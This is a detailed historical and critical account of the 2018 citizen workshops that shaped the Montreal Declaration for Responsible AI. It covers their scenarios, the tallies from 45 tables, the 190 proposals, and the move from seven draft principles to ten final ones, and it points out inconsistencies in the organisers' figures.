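# The 2018 public workshops behind the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI

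## The draft principles and the design of the sessions, November 2017 to February 2018

The Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence is a non-binding statement of ethical principles for people who build, use or regulate AI. The Université de Montréal presented a first version (the Draft Declaration), with seven principles, on 3 November 2017, and launched the Final Declaration, with ten, on 4 December 2018. In between, it invited the public to debate the draft in libraries, a museum, an arts centre and other places, mostly in Quebec. The organisers called this work co-construction, meaning that citizens, experts and interest groups would work out principles and recommendations together. Most of the available information about the winter sessions comes from the organisers, above all from the progress report the project published under its own imprint on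 14 June 2018 (Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable, 2018; hereafter the June 2018 report).

### Montreal and the 2017 forum

By 2017 Montreal was a major centre of AI research. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, taught at the Université de Montréal, and Joëlle Pineau and Doina Precup taught at McGill University. The city had two well-known research institutes, MILA and IVADO, and a number of start-ups. Large companies were moving in too. According to a press release issued before the forum, Newswire.ca's *Montréal continuing to emerge as major AI player*, Pineau was about to head a new Facebook laboratory in the city and Precup the local office of DeepMind, Google's AI company.

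The same release announced the Forum on the Socially Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, held on 2 and 3 November 2017 at the Palais des congrès, the city's convention centre. The university, the convention centre and the Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's public research funders, created the forum together, partly to position Québec as an AI hub, according to the release. In the June 2018 report, the organisers instead say the forum was meant to provide a public space for reflection, raise awareness among politicians and industry, and promote work across disciplines. These motives are compatible, but a project meant both to help a local industry grow and to set its ethical limits will attract suspicion, and some critics later called the exercise technocratic.

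The Montreal Declaration had precedents for both its list of principles and its public consultation. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had produced its 23 Asilomar principles earlier in 2017, after a three-day conference, and more than 1,200 researchers signed them. The French data-protection authority had consulted the public for a report of December 2017. The Montreal organisers acknowledge both efforts, and present the scale of public participation and the use of stories about the near future as their own contributions.

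### Seven short principles

Nine people wrote the Draft Declaration. Six came from the Université de Montréal and its research centres: Bengio, the philosophers Marc-Antoine Dilhac and Christine Tappolet, the law professor Vincent Gautrais, the public-health professor Pascale Lehoux, and Martin Gibert, an ethics researcher who also advised IVADO. Guillaume Chicoisne worked at IVADO, Pineau at McGill, and the philosopher Peter Railton at the University of Michigan. They wrote one sentence for each of seven values.

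| Value | What the draft asks of AI development |
|---|---|
| Well-being | To aim, in the end, at the well-being of every sentient being |
| Autonomy | To foster the autonomy of humans and keep that of computer systems under responsible control |
| Justice | To promote justice and work to end discrimination, for instance by gender, age, ability, sexual orientation, origin or religion |
| Privacy | To guarantee respect for private life, and give users access to their data and to the kinds of information an algorithm draws on |
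| Knowledge | To encourage critical thinking and protect people from propaganda and manipulation |
| Democracy | To support informed participation in public life, cooperation and democratic debate |
| Responsibility | To have those who develop AI take responsibility by working against its risks |

In *Démarche et méthodologie*, the method part of the full report of December 2018, Dilhac and Abrassart (2018) distinguish values from principles. A principle states what a value requires of us, for example that we should increase well-being and respect autonomy. The draft states such principles but adds little else. Few people oppose justice, and the draft gives no guidance for cases where values such as privacy and well-being conflict.

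The organisers deliberately kept the draft sparse. They wanted wording simple enough for everyone to accept, which public debate could then interpret and complete. This gave participants a lot of freedom, but the sessions also sorted their concerns under the draft's seven values. The organisers saw that some concerns might not fit, so they allowed for "orphan" issues, which matched no principle in the draft and for which a table could propose an addition.

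### Why ask the public?

Dilhac, who directed the project's co-construction work with the design professor Christophe Abrassart, later gave a Canadian parliamentary committee three reasons for involving the public, in testimony published on openparliament.ca. First, AI concerns everyone, so everyone should be able to speak about its deployment. Second, its dilemmas involve many values, and in a diverse society experts alone cannot settle them. Third, the public will not trust the people behind AI unless it has taken part in the conversation, though Dilhac called participation necessary but not sufficient for trust. The third reason differs from the first two because it treats participation as a means to deploying AI.

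The point about values matters most, and the June 2018 report has a good example: a hypothetical medical application that cures serious diseases more effectively because it uses personal data without consent. Someone who puts well-being first will accept the application, and someone who puts consent first will not. A computer scientist can explain what it does with the data, but knowing this does not settle which value should take priority.

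The organisers then answer two standard objections to consulting the public. The first, the charge of ignorance, is that ordinary people lack the science, the training in argument and the grasp of law and politics that the subject demands. The second, the charge of populism, is that an unqualified public is easily swayed by demagogues and may back proposals that are unreasonable, or tyrannical towards minorities. The organisers grant that individuals, including experts, cannot be rid of prejudice, but argue that groups can correct for it if four conditions hold.

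**Diversity.** Each group should mix social backgrounds, genders, generations and ethnic origins, both for fairness and because people who see a subject from different sides improve the discussion. A small piece of evidence for the second reason comes from the Maison d'Haïti, a community centre in Montreal, where secondary-school students and retired people discussed a scenario about a smart refrigerator. They talked about cooking as a bond between people, with its "touch of love", which had not come up when other groups discussed the same refrigerator.

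**Information.** People who know nothing about a subject may only amplify one another's mistakes, so they need accessible and reliable information before the debate.

People favour opinions that confirm their own, and groups tend to drift towards extremes, so a group that starts out wary of AI will probably finish hostile to it. The organisers used facilitators and wrote unexpected events into the scenarios to counter these tendencies.

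**Repetition.** Nobody can hold such a conversation with millions of people at once. The organisers therefore wanted small groups, and many of them.

Experts had a supporting role. They were to explain, for example, how a diagnostic algorithm learns, and to sit at the tables as citizens, which the organisers hoped would reduce both the experts' overconfidence and other people's deference. The ethicists were also to look after the conditions of debate, clarify what was at stake, and tell participants which of their arguments were known to be mistaken or biased, and why. This is reasonable enough for errors of fact or logic, but it is less clear who is entitled to call a value judgement mistaken, and the organisers themselves write that such choices do not belong to a minority, even an expert one.

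### The appeal to Condorcet

The June 2018 report also offers a mathematical argument for the value of many groups. The Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician of the French Revolution, showed that a group's majority judgement is more accurate than that of its individual members, and becomes more accurate as the group gets larger. This holds if each member is right more than half the time and judges independently of the others.

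If three people answer a yes-or-no question and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right when all three are (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432). The sum is 0.648, so the group does better than any of its members. If each member is right only 40% of the time, the group does worse than any of its members, and its accuracy falls further as it grows.

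| Independent voters | Majority correct if each is right 60% of the time | Majority correct if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 9 | 73.3% | 26.7% |
| 101 | about 98% | about 2% |

Whether a larger group judges better therefore depends on whether its members start out more or less than 50% likely to be right. The organisers accept that nobody can ensure they start above 50% in a very large group, and they propose discussion as a remedy, on the grounds that people become more competent when they talk under good conditions. They also concede that people who talk to each other no longer judge independently. This can cancel the whole benefit of the group's size. If two of the three voters simply copy the first, the group is right 60% of the time, the same as one voter alone.

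They consider the trade-off worthwhile because, in their view, discussion guarantees the condition of competence. "Guarantees" is too strong, because discussion may raise competence but can also lower it when groups drift towards extremes, a risk they warn about themselves.

The argument can be read more generously by treating each table (one small discussion group with its facilitator) as a single voter. The members of a table influence one another, but separate tables do not, so repeating the exercise restores some of the lost independence. It does not restore all of it, because the tables heard similar introductions and worked from the same booklet and a common stock of scenarios. Anything misleading in this material would bias them all in the same direction.

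A deeper difficulty is that Condorcet's theorem assumes the question has a correct answer. The question of whether a judge ought to use an algorithm that predicts reoffending may not have one, even though the question of whether its predictions are accurate does. Some philosophers do hold that political questions have better and worse answers. When Dilhac and Abrassart reprinted the passage in December, they added references to David Estlund and Hélène Landemore, who defend democracy partly for the quality of its decisions. But the original argument for consulting the public was that reasonable people rank values differently, and the theorem adds very little to that argument. A simpler and better argument for many small groups is that they raise concerns a single group would miss.

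### How a session worked

The sessions came in two main formats. A citizen café was a free three-hour meeting open to anyone, usually held in a public library. A co-construction day brought citizens, experts and interest groups together from morning to late afternoon. The organisers published a standard timetable for each.

| Stage | Citizen café | Co-construction day |
|---|---|---|
| Welcome | 13:00–13:30 | 8:30–9:00 |
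| Introduction to AI, its ethics and the scenarios | 13:30–14:00 | 9:00–10:00 |
| Work at the tables on ethical issues in 2025 | One hour, from 14:00 | 10:00–11:30, then plenary to 12:30 |
| Lunch | None | 12:30–13:30 |
| Work at the tables on measures for 2018–2020 | Until 16:00 | 13:30–14:45 |
| Plenary on the results | 16:00–16:30 | 15:00–16:00, closing remarks to 16:30 |

The full day gave people only about 45 minutes more at their tables than the café did. Much of the extra time went to plenary discussion, where participants could hear from other tables. The information phase lasted half an hour at a library café and an hour on a full day, which is not much for newcomers to machine learning. It is the weakest part of the organisers' answer to the charge that participants knew too little.

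The organisers adapted the café from the "world café" method, in which people change tables at intervals and carry ideas with them. They kept each participant at the same table so that discussions could go deeper. Their June 2018 report gives the table size as 6 to 10 people, while their English web summary, Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI, gives 5 to 8.

Each participant received a booklet containing the draft principles, a glossary, and a list, with examples, of the kinds of measure a table might recommend, such as a law, a label, a professional code or a research programme.

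Each discussion started from a scenario, a short story set in Quebec in 2025. In one, a man named Olivier learns from his phone that one of his 126 "digital twins", people with a health profile like his, has been diagnosed with depression, which raises the question of whether he should see a doctor. The organisers used eighteen such stories that winter, on health, education, the smart city, policing and justice, and work. They chose 2025 because it was close and fell in the middle of the decade in which they expected AI to spread through society.

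From the scenario a table worked through three steps:

1. Participants wrote down ethical issues for 2025, each on their own, on sticky notes. They then discussed the notes together and chose two or three priority issues.
2. They turned back to the present and formulated proposals, measures that Quebec could adopt between 2018 and 2020 to deal with those issues.
3. They wrote the front page of an imaginary newspaper dated 2020, with a headline and opening paragraph about the launch of one important measure.

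Participants recorded their table's results on a poster as they went along. The newspaper reported a measure as already launched so that they had to think about who would run it and what had to happen first.

Planners call this way of working foresight. Participants imagine a future, then reason back to what would lead towards it or away from it. Abrassart's laboratory at the university, the Lab Ville Prospective, had developed the workshop method. It suits public debate because nobody is an expert on 2025, so a librarian and an engineer start from a shared uncertainty. The danger is that whoever writes the story decides what the problem is. Aware of this, the organisers complained that debate on self-driving cars had shrunk to whom a car should hit when it cannot avoid a crash, and wrote a scenario about sharing the street instead. Even so, the introductory talks ended by asking how society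 should be organised to make ethical use of intelligent machines, which leaves little room for someone who would prefer to do without some of them.

### Places and dates

The organisers chose public libraries because they expected them to play a key part in how society takes up AI. Libraries in Quebec and the rest of Canada were changing from places that lend books into places where people also learn digital skills, borrow tools and hold discussions. The team also knew the field: Abrassart had published research in 2015 on redesigning Montreal's libraries, and Marie Martel was a professor of library science. For the full-day sessions, the organisers picked two prominent venues: the Société des arts technologiques (SAT), a digital-arts centre in Montreal, and the Musée de la civilisation in Quebec City.

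The workshops began on 16 February 2018 with about thirty students at a winter school of the Institut du Nouveau Monde (INM), a Quebec organisation that promotes citizen participation. The first library café followed two weeks later. The university had presented the draft at the Henri-Bourassa Library on 18 January, but in a talk rather than a workshop. The dates below come from the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI's *Co-construction activities (2017-2018)*.

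| Type of session | Places and dates in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Winter school | INM, 16–18 February |
| Library cafés | Père-Ambroise, 3 March; Mordecai-Richler, 10 March and 27 April; du Boisé, 17 March; Benny, 18 March; Multiculturelle (Laval), 24 March; Sainte-Julie, 25 March; Paul-Aimé-Paiement (Quebec City), 7 April |
| Co-construction days | SAT, 13 March; Musée de la civilisation, 6 April |
| Workshops in a university course on ethics and internal security | 22 March and 12 April |
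| Discussion in a community centre | Maison d'Haïti, 25 April |

That makes fourteen sessions, which fits the organisers' "about fifteen". Two philosophy students, Pauline Noiseau and Xavier Boileau, ran the one at the Maison d'Haïti and several other cafés outside the libraries. Their sessions lasted two hours, used very short scenarios and allowed more free discussion. People could also answer an online questionnaire or send in a written brief. Gupta used *AI Ethics*, the page of a Montreal meetup group, to advertise separate working sessions on the draft.

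### Who came

In June the organisers reported more than 500 participants for the winter sessions alone. In December Dilhac and Abrassart gave the same figure for February to October, although further workshops had taken place in the meantime. The figure is best treated as approximate.

There is much less information about who these people were. The gender chart covers 122 men and 105 women, fewer than half of the people the organisers count, so the near-parity they report applies only to those 227. A large majority of respondents had some post-secondary education, and the largest age group was 19 to 34. Other charts show level of schooling and occupation, but none shows income or ethnic origin, although the organisers had named social background and ethnic origin among the kinds of diversity a good group needs.

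Participants chose to come after seeing an invitation. University faculties and research centres reached people who already worked with AI. Social media and partners' websites reached the wider public, though the organisers found that each library's own local efforts were most effective at attracting people. The organisers did not select participants at random from the population, as conveners of citizens' assemblies usually do to make the group representative. The sessions can therefore show what arguments and worries people raise when they discuss AI, but not how common those views are in Quebec. The organisers said that co-construction was not an opinion poll.

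The published list of participants, which includes only those who agreed to appear, names at least four of the nine drafters (Chicoisne, Dilhac, Gibert and Lehoux). It also names at least seven people whom the June 2018 report thanks for facilitating or taking notes. This is consistent with the plan to have experts take part as citizens, and four drafters among so many participants cannot have steered the whole exercise. But the list does not give anyone's table or role, so readers cannot tell where drafters were helping to judge their own text.

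These limits affect how much authority the results have. In June the organisers wrote in their chapter on method that co-construction would yield recommendations with "strong" democratic legitimacy. In the December version of that chapter, Dilhac and Abrassart claim only "a certain" democratic legitimacy, which is easier to defend when the participants were a few hundred volunteers. The summary at the front of the December document still describes the legitimacy as "strong".

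## What participants debated and proposed, February to May 2018

Every table began its discussion with a scenario, which shaped the participants' answers. Most of the eighteen scenarios put an ordinary Quebecer in a situation with no obviously right choice.

After one of his 126 digital twins is diagnosed with depression, Olivier is advised to visit a mental-health centre, work less than 40 hours a week and exercise more. He ignores the advice because he is busy with a contract that matters to his career. Over the following months he learns that 25 of his twins have had a similar diagnosis.

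In the parole scenario, which despite its title is about sentencing, a woman named Sylvia hacks her unfaithful partner's connected fridge, and he ends up in hospital with an allergic reaction. An algorithm estimates an 80% chance that she will reoffend within two years and recommends two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The judge instead gives her probation and a place on a rehabilitation programme so new that the algorithm has no data on it. In another scenario, a family's fridge nudges them towards healthier food, and participants had to consider how the family and its insurer should share the gains.

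The June 2018 report from Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable follows two tables of participants from first notes to final front page. The organisers chose both examples, which show what a table could do but may not be typical.

### Self-driving cars at a Montreal library

Eight people met for three hours at a public library. It was apparently the Mordecai-Richler, since the organisers elsewhere attribute one of the group's proposals to a table there. The participants were interested in new technology, and they walked and cycled with their families.

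In their scenario, self-driving cars travel at 50 km/h on main roads behind safety barriers, and at 25 km/h elsewhere. Cyclists protest against the barriers by throwing themselves in front of the cars. They feel safe doing so because the cars run in an "altruistic" mode, which protects the greatest number of people even at the passenger's expense. But one man has secretly reset his partner's car to protect her first, and it badly injures a protester.

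On their sticky notes, the participants asked who is responsible for an accident, whether someone could trace everybody's journeys, and whether only better-off people would enjoy smooth traffic. After about 45 minutes of discussion they voted by sticking coloured dots next to the ideas, and settled on three priority issues:

- **Security.** Hackers could easily attack a centralised traffic system, so the arrangement that keeps everyone moving also makes the city vulnerable.
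- **Justice.** The cars' settings might vary with social class, and some people might find themselves excluded.
- **Well-being and autonomy.** People might lose spontaneous journeys and freedom of movement, and the system would always know where they were.

The organisers call this choice original, because debates on self-driving cars usually concentrate on security, responsibility and privacy. Some of that originality came from the organisers, since the scenario was about sharing the street and they list justice as its main ethical issue. But the scenario does not mention rich and poor neighbourhoods, so the participants raised the question of class themselves.

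The table then made six proposals, and the organisers published three of them. One was training in "collective vigilance", modelled on the driving licence. Another was a committee of several parties, with real decision-making power, to deal with incidents and injustices. The third was a review of the city's planning during the transition to self-driving cars.

The mock front page, dated 13 March 2020, announces the "first workshop in autonomous-mobility literacy". In the story, Quebec's public libraries offer a course, with test rides, on sharing the street, the settings of the algorithms and ways to get involved in the city's committee. The idea is modest and practical, and participants may have chosen libraries because they were meeting in one. Hacking, the first issue on the table's list, has largely dropped out by this stage, unless "collective vigilance" covers it.

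### Job losses at a logistics firm

The other table, at the full-day session in Montreal, brought together nearly ten researchers and experts on work, social participation and corporate responsibility, including a union employee. One citizen, who had already attended a library workshop, joined them.

Their scenario concerned Zéro Carbone Logistique, a fictional green company with 3,000 employees in Montreal. To stay competitive, it plans to automate, which could remove 1,000 jobs and change another 1,000. One founder wants to re-employ people in a data-processing business set up with a web giant. The union representative objects that such businesses underpay their workers, and would prefer a cooperative. The investors want a quick decision.

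The notes at this table were more political than those at the library. Participants asked whether productivity gains could pay for the transition if companies avoid tax, and whether employees may refuse to have their know-how turned into data for machines. After at least an hour of discussion, the dots were spread fairly evenly, so the group merged its ideas into three broad issues. The first was the power of the big technology companies, which hinders the fair sharing of AI's benefits and keeps out newcomers such as cooperatives. Second, the group objected to fatalism and talk of urgency, which leave no time for informed democratic debate. Third, it wanted to settle who is responsible for the transition: the company alone, the state, the unions or the education system.

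The front page, dated 18 February 2020, reports the first measures of a joint interministerial committee on the "responsible digital transition". According to the article, the committee was born on 14 March 2018, the day after the workshop. It launches four programmes:

- a digital insurance fund of $2 billion, financed from AI's productivity gains, to help people retrain and adapt
- an agreement with colleges and universities to renew their courses faster
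- support for cooperatives of self-employed workers
- a literacy fund of $10 billion over five years

The participants modelled the insurance fund on Quebec's parental insurance and thought the same model could inspire a minimum income. They named no source of money for the much larger literacy fund.

The organisers are too generous when they praise the table's "institutional creativity" and describe most of its measures as unprecedented. The scenario already contains a cooperative, and it ends with the founder and the union representative wishing they had asked a public service for advice earlier, without knowing which one. People who have just read that are quite likely to propose cooperatives and a new public body. The insurance fund is better evidence of the group's inventiveness, because nothing like it appears in the scenario.

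### Priority issues at the 45 tables

The organisers counted how many tables gave priority to an issue under each of the draft's seven principles.

| Principle | Education (9 tables) | Policing and justice (8) | Work (5) | Health (12) | Smart city (11) | Published total (45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 6 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 5 | 29 |
| Autonomy | 7 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 26 |
| Privacy | 6 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 25 |
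| Well-being | 6 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 23 |
| Knowledge | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 21 |
| Justice | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 21 |
| Democracy | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 16 |

The justice row contains an error, because its five figures add up to 23, not 21. The mistake may be in the education column, since the organisers' commentary lists the principles that six education tables chose, and justice is not among them. *Rapport des résultats des ateliers de coconstruction de l'hiver* (Voarino, Vézy and colleagues, 2018), the results part of the full December report, repeats the same figures uncorrected.

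The ranking is also less reliable than it looks. The 45 tables chose at most three priority issues each, or 135 altogether, but the published totals add up to 161, so some issues must have been counted under more than one principle. The logistics table's three issues, for example, covered six of the seven principles, all except privacy. The ranking has no row for security, which the library table put first, because security was not in the draft.

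Responsibility ranked first overall because of the health tables, which outnumbered those of any other sector. At the 33 tables on other subjects, autonomy led responsibility by 21 to 19. The differences between sectors are more informative than the overall ranking.

All five tables discussing work gave priority to justice. Participants wanted AI's gains divided fairly between social groups and between cities and regions, and they wanted hiring algorithms that do not discriminate. Only one of the five chose privacy, compared with nine of the twelve tables discussing health. Participants at the health tables worried about hackers, private companies' access to medical data, and the reuse of data for a purpose other than the original one. Some wanted patients to own their data outright.

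Nine of the eleven smart-city tables chose autonomy, and seven chose democracy. Participants across the sectors used "autonomy" to mean the freedom to go against an AI's recommendation and the freedom to avoid such tools altogether without becoming an outcast. In education, seven of the nine tables chose autonomy and only one chose democracy. Much of the discussion there concerned the teacher's role alongside a machine such as AlterEgo, a fictional assistant that measures pupils' attention through a wristband. Some participants feared that teachers would become useless, while others imagined an infinitely patient machine sharing the work with a teacher who handles emotions and relationships.

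The scenarios again explain part of this. The organisers designed the digital-twins story around privacy and the logistics story around sharing productivity gains, and participants at those sectors' tables discussed both issues.

### Who has the last word?

Participants expected AI to save time, for example by reducing delays in the courts. But according to the organisers, most of them wanted AI to remain a tool and a human to make the final decision, whether in court, in hiring or in medicine. One person summed this up as "L'IA propose, l'humain dispose" (AI proposes, humans dispose).

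It is less clear when a human should step in. At the Société des arts technologiques in Montreal, participants discussing preventive arrest held that AI must have no right to pass judgement on human behaviour. At the Musée de la civilisation, participants discussing the parole scenario asked for a right to appeal any decision by a computer to a human judge. This right assumes that a computer may decide first, which the first group rejected.

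The organisers present the right of appeal as the consensus, alongside a "fundamental" right to be judged by a human being. These rights differ because, if only the appeal is guaranteed, a defendant who cannot afford one may never see a human judge.

Participants had another reason for these demands besides a fear of errors. Voarino and colleagues report that participants in one justice workshop objected that an algorithm gives a static picture of a person, although anyone can change course. They were ready to add this capacity to change, which they called agency, to the Declaration's principles. Sylvia's case fits their objection, because the algorithm could not take account of the one programme designed to change her behaviour.

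### The 190 proposals

Across the 45 tables, the organisers counted 190 proposals that participants had written on their posters. They sorted them into eleven categories.

| Category | Proposals | Tables that made them |
|---|---|---|
| Legal measures | 47 | 34 |
| Training | 36 | 29 |
| Institutions and other bodies | 32 | 26 |
| Evaluation of AI, including certification | 20 | 18 |
| Codes of ethics or conduct | 15 | 15 |
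| Public participation | 13 | 13 |
| Research programmes | 9 | 9 |
| Digital tools | 6 | 6 |
| Professional frameworks and internal policies | 4 | 4 |
| Incentives | 4 | 3 |
| Public policies and guidelines | 4 | 3 |

The first column adds up the organisers' five sector tables, with one correction. The table for work lists "legal measures" twice, once with 8 proposals and once with 5, and omits training. If the 8 are training proposals, the overall figures are 47 legal, 36 training, 32 institutional and 75 other proposals, which match the organisers' published percentages (25, 19, 17 and 39). If the 5 were training proposals instead, legal measures would come to 26% and training to 17%, which do not match.

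The organisers also made some smaller errors. They mention 36 proposals on policing and justice, but the figures in their table add up to 34, which is the number needed to reach the total of 190. One heading refers to "9 of 10" health tables, but there were twelve.

A more serious problem is that the June 2018 report overstates its main finding. The organisers write that all the tables agreed on three measures: laws, training for everyone, and independent bodies to oversee AI. By their own count, 34, 29 and 26 of the 45 tables proposed these, respectively. In education, only one table in nine proposed a new body. Participants may have discussed such measures without putting them on their posters, but nobody counted those conversations. The figures support the weaker claim that each of the three measures came up in every sector.

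In health, participants at eight of the twelve tables proposed some form of evaluation, mainly an ethical certificate for algorithms and robots. The government or independent bodies would award the certificate on criteria that included transparency, safety and relevance, and it would apply mostly to products from private companies. Participants at one table at the Mordecai-Richler Library wanted health robots and their tools to be certified before use.

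Several justice tables proposed open-source code for AI in the courts, or even for all AI in the public sector. A table on education suggested accrediting people in each school to introduce AI gradually. A table on work wanted users to be able to correct an AI's biases, much as they edit Wikipedia.

Participants discussing the connected fridge proposed some of the most inventive institutions. One was a public board, modelled on Quebec's rental housing board, that would set the price of connected objects and certify that the data belong to the owner. The owner could then refuse to share the data with the manufacturer or the insurer without penalty. Another was an independent data authority with a public forum, where users' complaints would put pressure on companies to behave. At the winter school of the Institut du Nouveau Monde in February, one table of participants suggested a toll-free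 number for reporting discrimination by connected objects.

The most radical idea, which came from the same winter-school discussions, was to nationalise AI and make it a public service with computer scientists as civil servants. The organisers attribute it to "certain tables" but cite only one. They also list a moratorium among the legal proposals, without explaining what it would cover or how many tables wanted it. The introductory talks had framed the day around how to make good use of AI, but a few participants went beyond that question.

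### What counting by table hides

Voarino and colleagues counted an issue or proposal once for each table that agreed on it. This suits a process built on group discussion, but the counts do not measure how many people held a view.

The organisers write repeatedly of what "the majority" or "the great majority" of participants thought, including on the human's final decision, but they give no count of people. The number of tables that adopted an issue is a poor guide to how many participants supported it. If each of the 45 tables had eight members and adopted an issue whenever at least five supported it, an issue adopted by 29 tables could have had as few as 145 supporters out of 360 (40%), with five at each of those tables and none elsewhere. It could have had as many as 296 (82%), with all eight members at those tables and four at each of the other 16.

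Dissent is even harder to trace. Participants at the library table voted with dots, but the organisers did not publish the votes, and an idea that lost at every table would not show up in the totals. Some disagreements appear in the quotations. Voarino and colleagues found no consensus on whether individual or collective interests should come first. One participant called the digital twins a "very libertarian" way of doing things. Another asked whether everyone should have to share their data if the common good requires it, and left that for society to decide.

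Just over 80 people answered the online questionnaire. Most feared that companies' pursuit of profit would push AI in the wrong direction, but some saw the private sector as the best protection against political agendas. The accounts of the table discussions barely mention the second view, perhaps because few participants held it or because the tables rarely put it on their posters.

The counts probably exclude the session at the Maison d'Haïti, because it did not follow the standard method and Voarino and colleagues used such sessions only to enrich their analysis. Other groups had used the fridge scenario to discuss data, insurers and the risk that everyone would end up with the same standard profile. When participants at the Maison d'Haïti talked about cooking, they focused instead on authenticity, social skills and affection.

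## From the workshop results to the final Declaration, June to December 2018

In their progress report of 14 June 2018, the organisers identified several concerns that fitted poorly under the draft's seven principles. Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable wrote that these concerns "could lead" to new principles, and quoted participants to show why.

None of the seven principles mentioned the environment. One participant complained that "we forget to talk about the environmental aspect", and pointed to the energy and space that data storage uses. The organisers also proposed splitting the justice principle in two. A diversity principle would combat discrimination and stop algorithms from sorting people into a few standard profiles, while an equity principle would spread AI's benefits and reduce inequality.

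They were less sure about prudence and transparency, and put a question mark after each. The case for prudence was that people trust algorithms too readily. One participant noted that because the method is scientific, people might overlook "that the algorithm can be wrong: prudence". Transparency would let people understand an algorithm's decision and respond to it. A table on hiring at the Mordecai-Richler Library wanted decisions explained "in natural language". But participants warned twice that transparency might help hackers.

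The organisers drew these suggestions from the discussions as a whole and did not count how many tables raised each one, so the environmental principle could have come from one remark or dozens. They also acknowledged that the winter scenarios had barely touched on the environment, so any remark about it is better evidence of a participant's own concern than one prompted by a scenario would be.

### The questionnaire, the briefs and the autumn sessions

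Ideas also came from an online questionnaire with 35 questions, five for each draft principle. *Rapport de la coconstruction en ligne et des mémoires reçus* (Gibert, 2018) reports that 83 people answered it, 17 of them in English. Several knew a lot about AI, so the respondents were no more representative of Quebec than the workshop participants.

The questionnaire covered subjects that the winter scenarios had left out. A very large majority of respondents rejected autonomous weapons that can kill people. All respondents wanted to know who receives their personal data. They were divided on whether to worry about people who prefer an AI's company to that of humans, and on whether anyone should develop an AI capable of feeling well-being.

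The team also called for written briefs in November 2017, with a deadline at the end of April, and received about fifteen. They came from individuals and from organisations such as Quebec's access-to-information commission, its order of engineers, a technology industry association and the meetup group that had held its own working sessions. This channel favoured people with the time and confidence to write, and it let them comment on the draft phrase by phrase, while workshop participants mostly raised issues and proposed measures.

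The briefs devoted the most space to privacy. Ariane Quintal, Matthew Sample and Eric Racine, for example, objected that the draft seemed to assume that people share their data, and that it offered them only access to the data afterwards. They wanted privacy to be the default.

The team held further meetings in the autumn. On 25 September it discussed cultural diversity with professionals from arts organisations, including associations of publishers, poets and film directors. On 9 October, 26 people attended a full-day workshop in Paris, with one table each on democracy, the environment and work. On 17 October about fifty elected officials and employees from trade unions met in Montreal to discuss how AI would change work.

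The democracy table in Paris started from a scenario in which a fake video of a president spreads two weeks before an election. Its seven participants worried that automatically removing false news would damage free expression. They preferred a red, yellow or green reliability label issued by a body independent of government, open-source tools to detect fakes, and the teaching of critical thinking.

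*La coconstruction de l'automne 2018* (Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable, 2018) reports that the autumn activities fed into the policy recommendations, but mentions no effect on the principles. It covers the arts meeting, the Paris workshop and an exercise in which graduate students wrote policy briefs. It leaves out the trade-union session, so readers cannot use it to compare what the fifty trade unionists asked for with what the Declaration contains.

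These extra events also explain why the organisers give different totals. In June they counted about fifteen winter workshops over three months. Dilhac later told a parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that there had been more than 20 events over eight months, including some in Paris and Brussels. He was apparently counting public events of all kinds. The dated list from Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI has 20 entries between February and October: the fourteen winter sessions, the three autumn meetings, the student exercise, a lecture and the presentation of the June results. Brussels is not on the list and would bring the total to 21.

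### Who wrote the final text

According to Dilhac and Abrassart, the workshops set the directions, and committees of experts then analysed them further and wrote recommendations. The experts were to follow those directions and remain "faithful" to the workshops' proposals.

That promise applies to the policy recommendations. Dilhac and Abrassart make a weaker claim about the principles. They write that the Declaration is the product of several kinds of consultation and further reflection, not simply a record of what people said in the workshops. In choosing principles, the team considered the public's expectations, but it also wanted to cover the priority issues, balance the values against one another and keep the whole coherent. They add that there was no algorithm for this task. This is a reasonable way to write a declaration, but it left the team a lot of discretion.

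Montréal Declaration Responsible AI's web page *The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* lists eighteen people in the scientific team behind the text. All nine people who wrote the draft are on the list, so they also helped decide how far the public debate should change it. The other nine include Abrassart, Voarino and Martel, who had worked on the workshops, and specialists in computer science, law, economics and ethics. All eighteen had posts or doctoral places at universities or research centres, and none is listed as representing a union, a community group or the public.

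### From seven principles to ten

The final text is much longer than the draft. Dilhac told the committee that it has 10 principles, 60 sub-principles and 35 policy recommendations. The *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (Montréal Declaration Responsible AI, 2018) has 62 numbered sub-principles, so his 60 is probably a round figure.

| Draft principle | Final principle | Main changes |
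|---|---|---|
| Well-being | Well-being | Still covers all sentient beings; adds working conditions, stress and anxiety |
| Autonomy | Respect for autonomy | Adds limits on imposed lifestyles, attention-capturing techniques and machines that people could mistake for humans |
| Justice | Equity; diversity inclusion | Equity covers discrimination and inequality; diversity covers standardised behaviour, filter bubbles and monopolies |
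| Privacy | Protection of privacy and intimacy | Extends access to personal data into extensive control over it; adds a right to disconnect |
| Knowledge | None of its own | Critical thinking and propaganda move to autonomy, and access to knowledge to autonomy and equity |
| Democracy | Democratic participation | Adds explanations of decisions, inspection of code and public control of AI |
| Responsibility | Responsibility; prudence | Responsibility now keeps decisions with humans; prudence takes over the duty to work against risks |
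| None | Solidarity | Human relationships, care and the sharing of risks |
| None | Sustainable development | Energy use, electronic waste and ecosystems |

The principles of sustainable development, equity, diversity and prudence all match suggestions made in June, although the drafters changed some of the contents. They moved discrimination from diversity to equity and shortened the list of examples, which now names social, sexual, ethnic, cultural and religious differences "among other things". That phrase may cover age and disability, which the list no longer mentions.

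The diversity principle addresses the other half of the June suggestion, the worry about standard profiles. Under it, developers should not lock people into a user profile or fix their identity, especially in education, justice or business. This is close to the objection from the justice workshop that an algorithm gives a static picture of someone who can change.

### Transparency and knowledge

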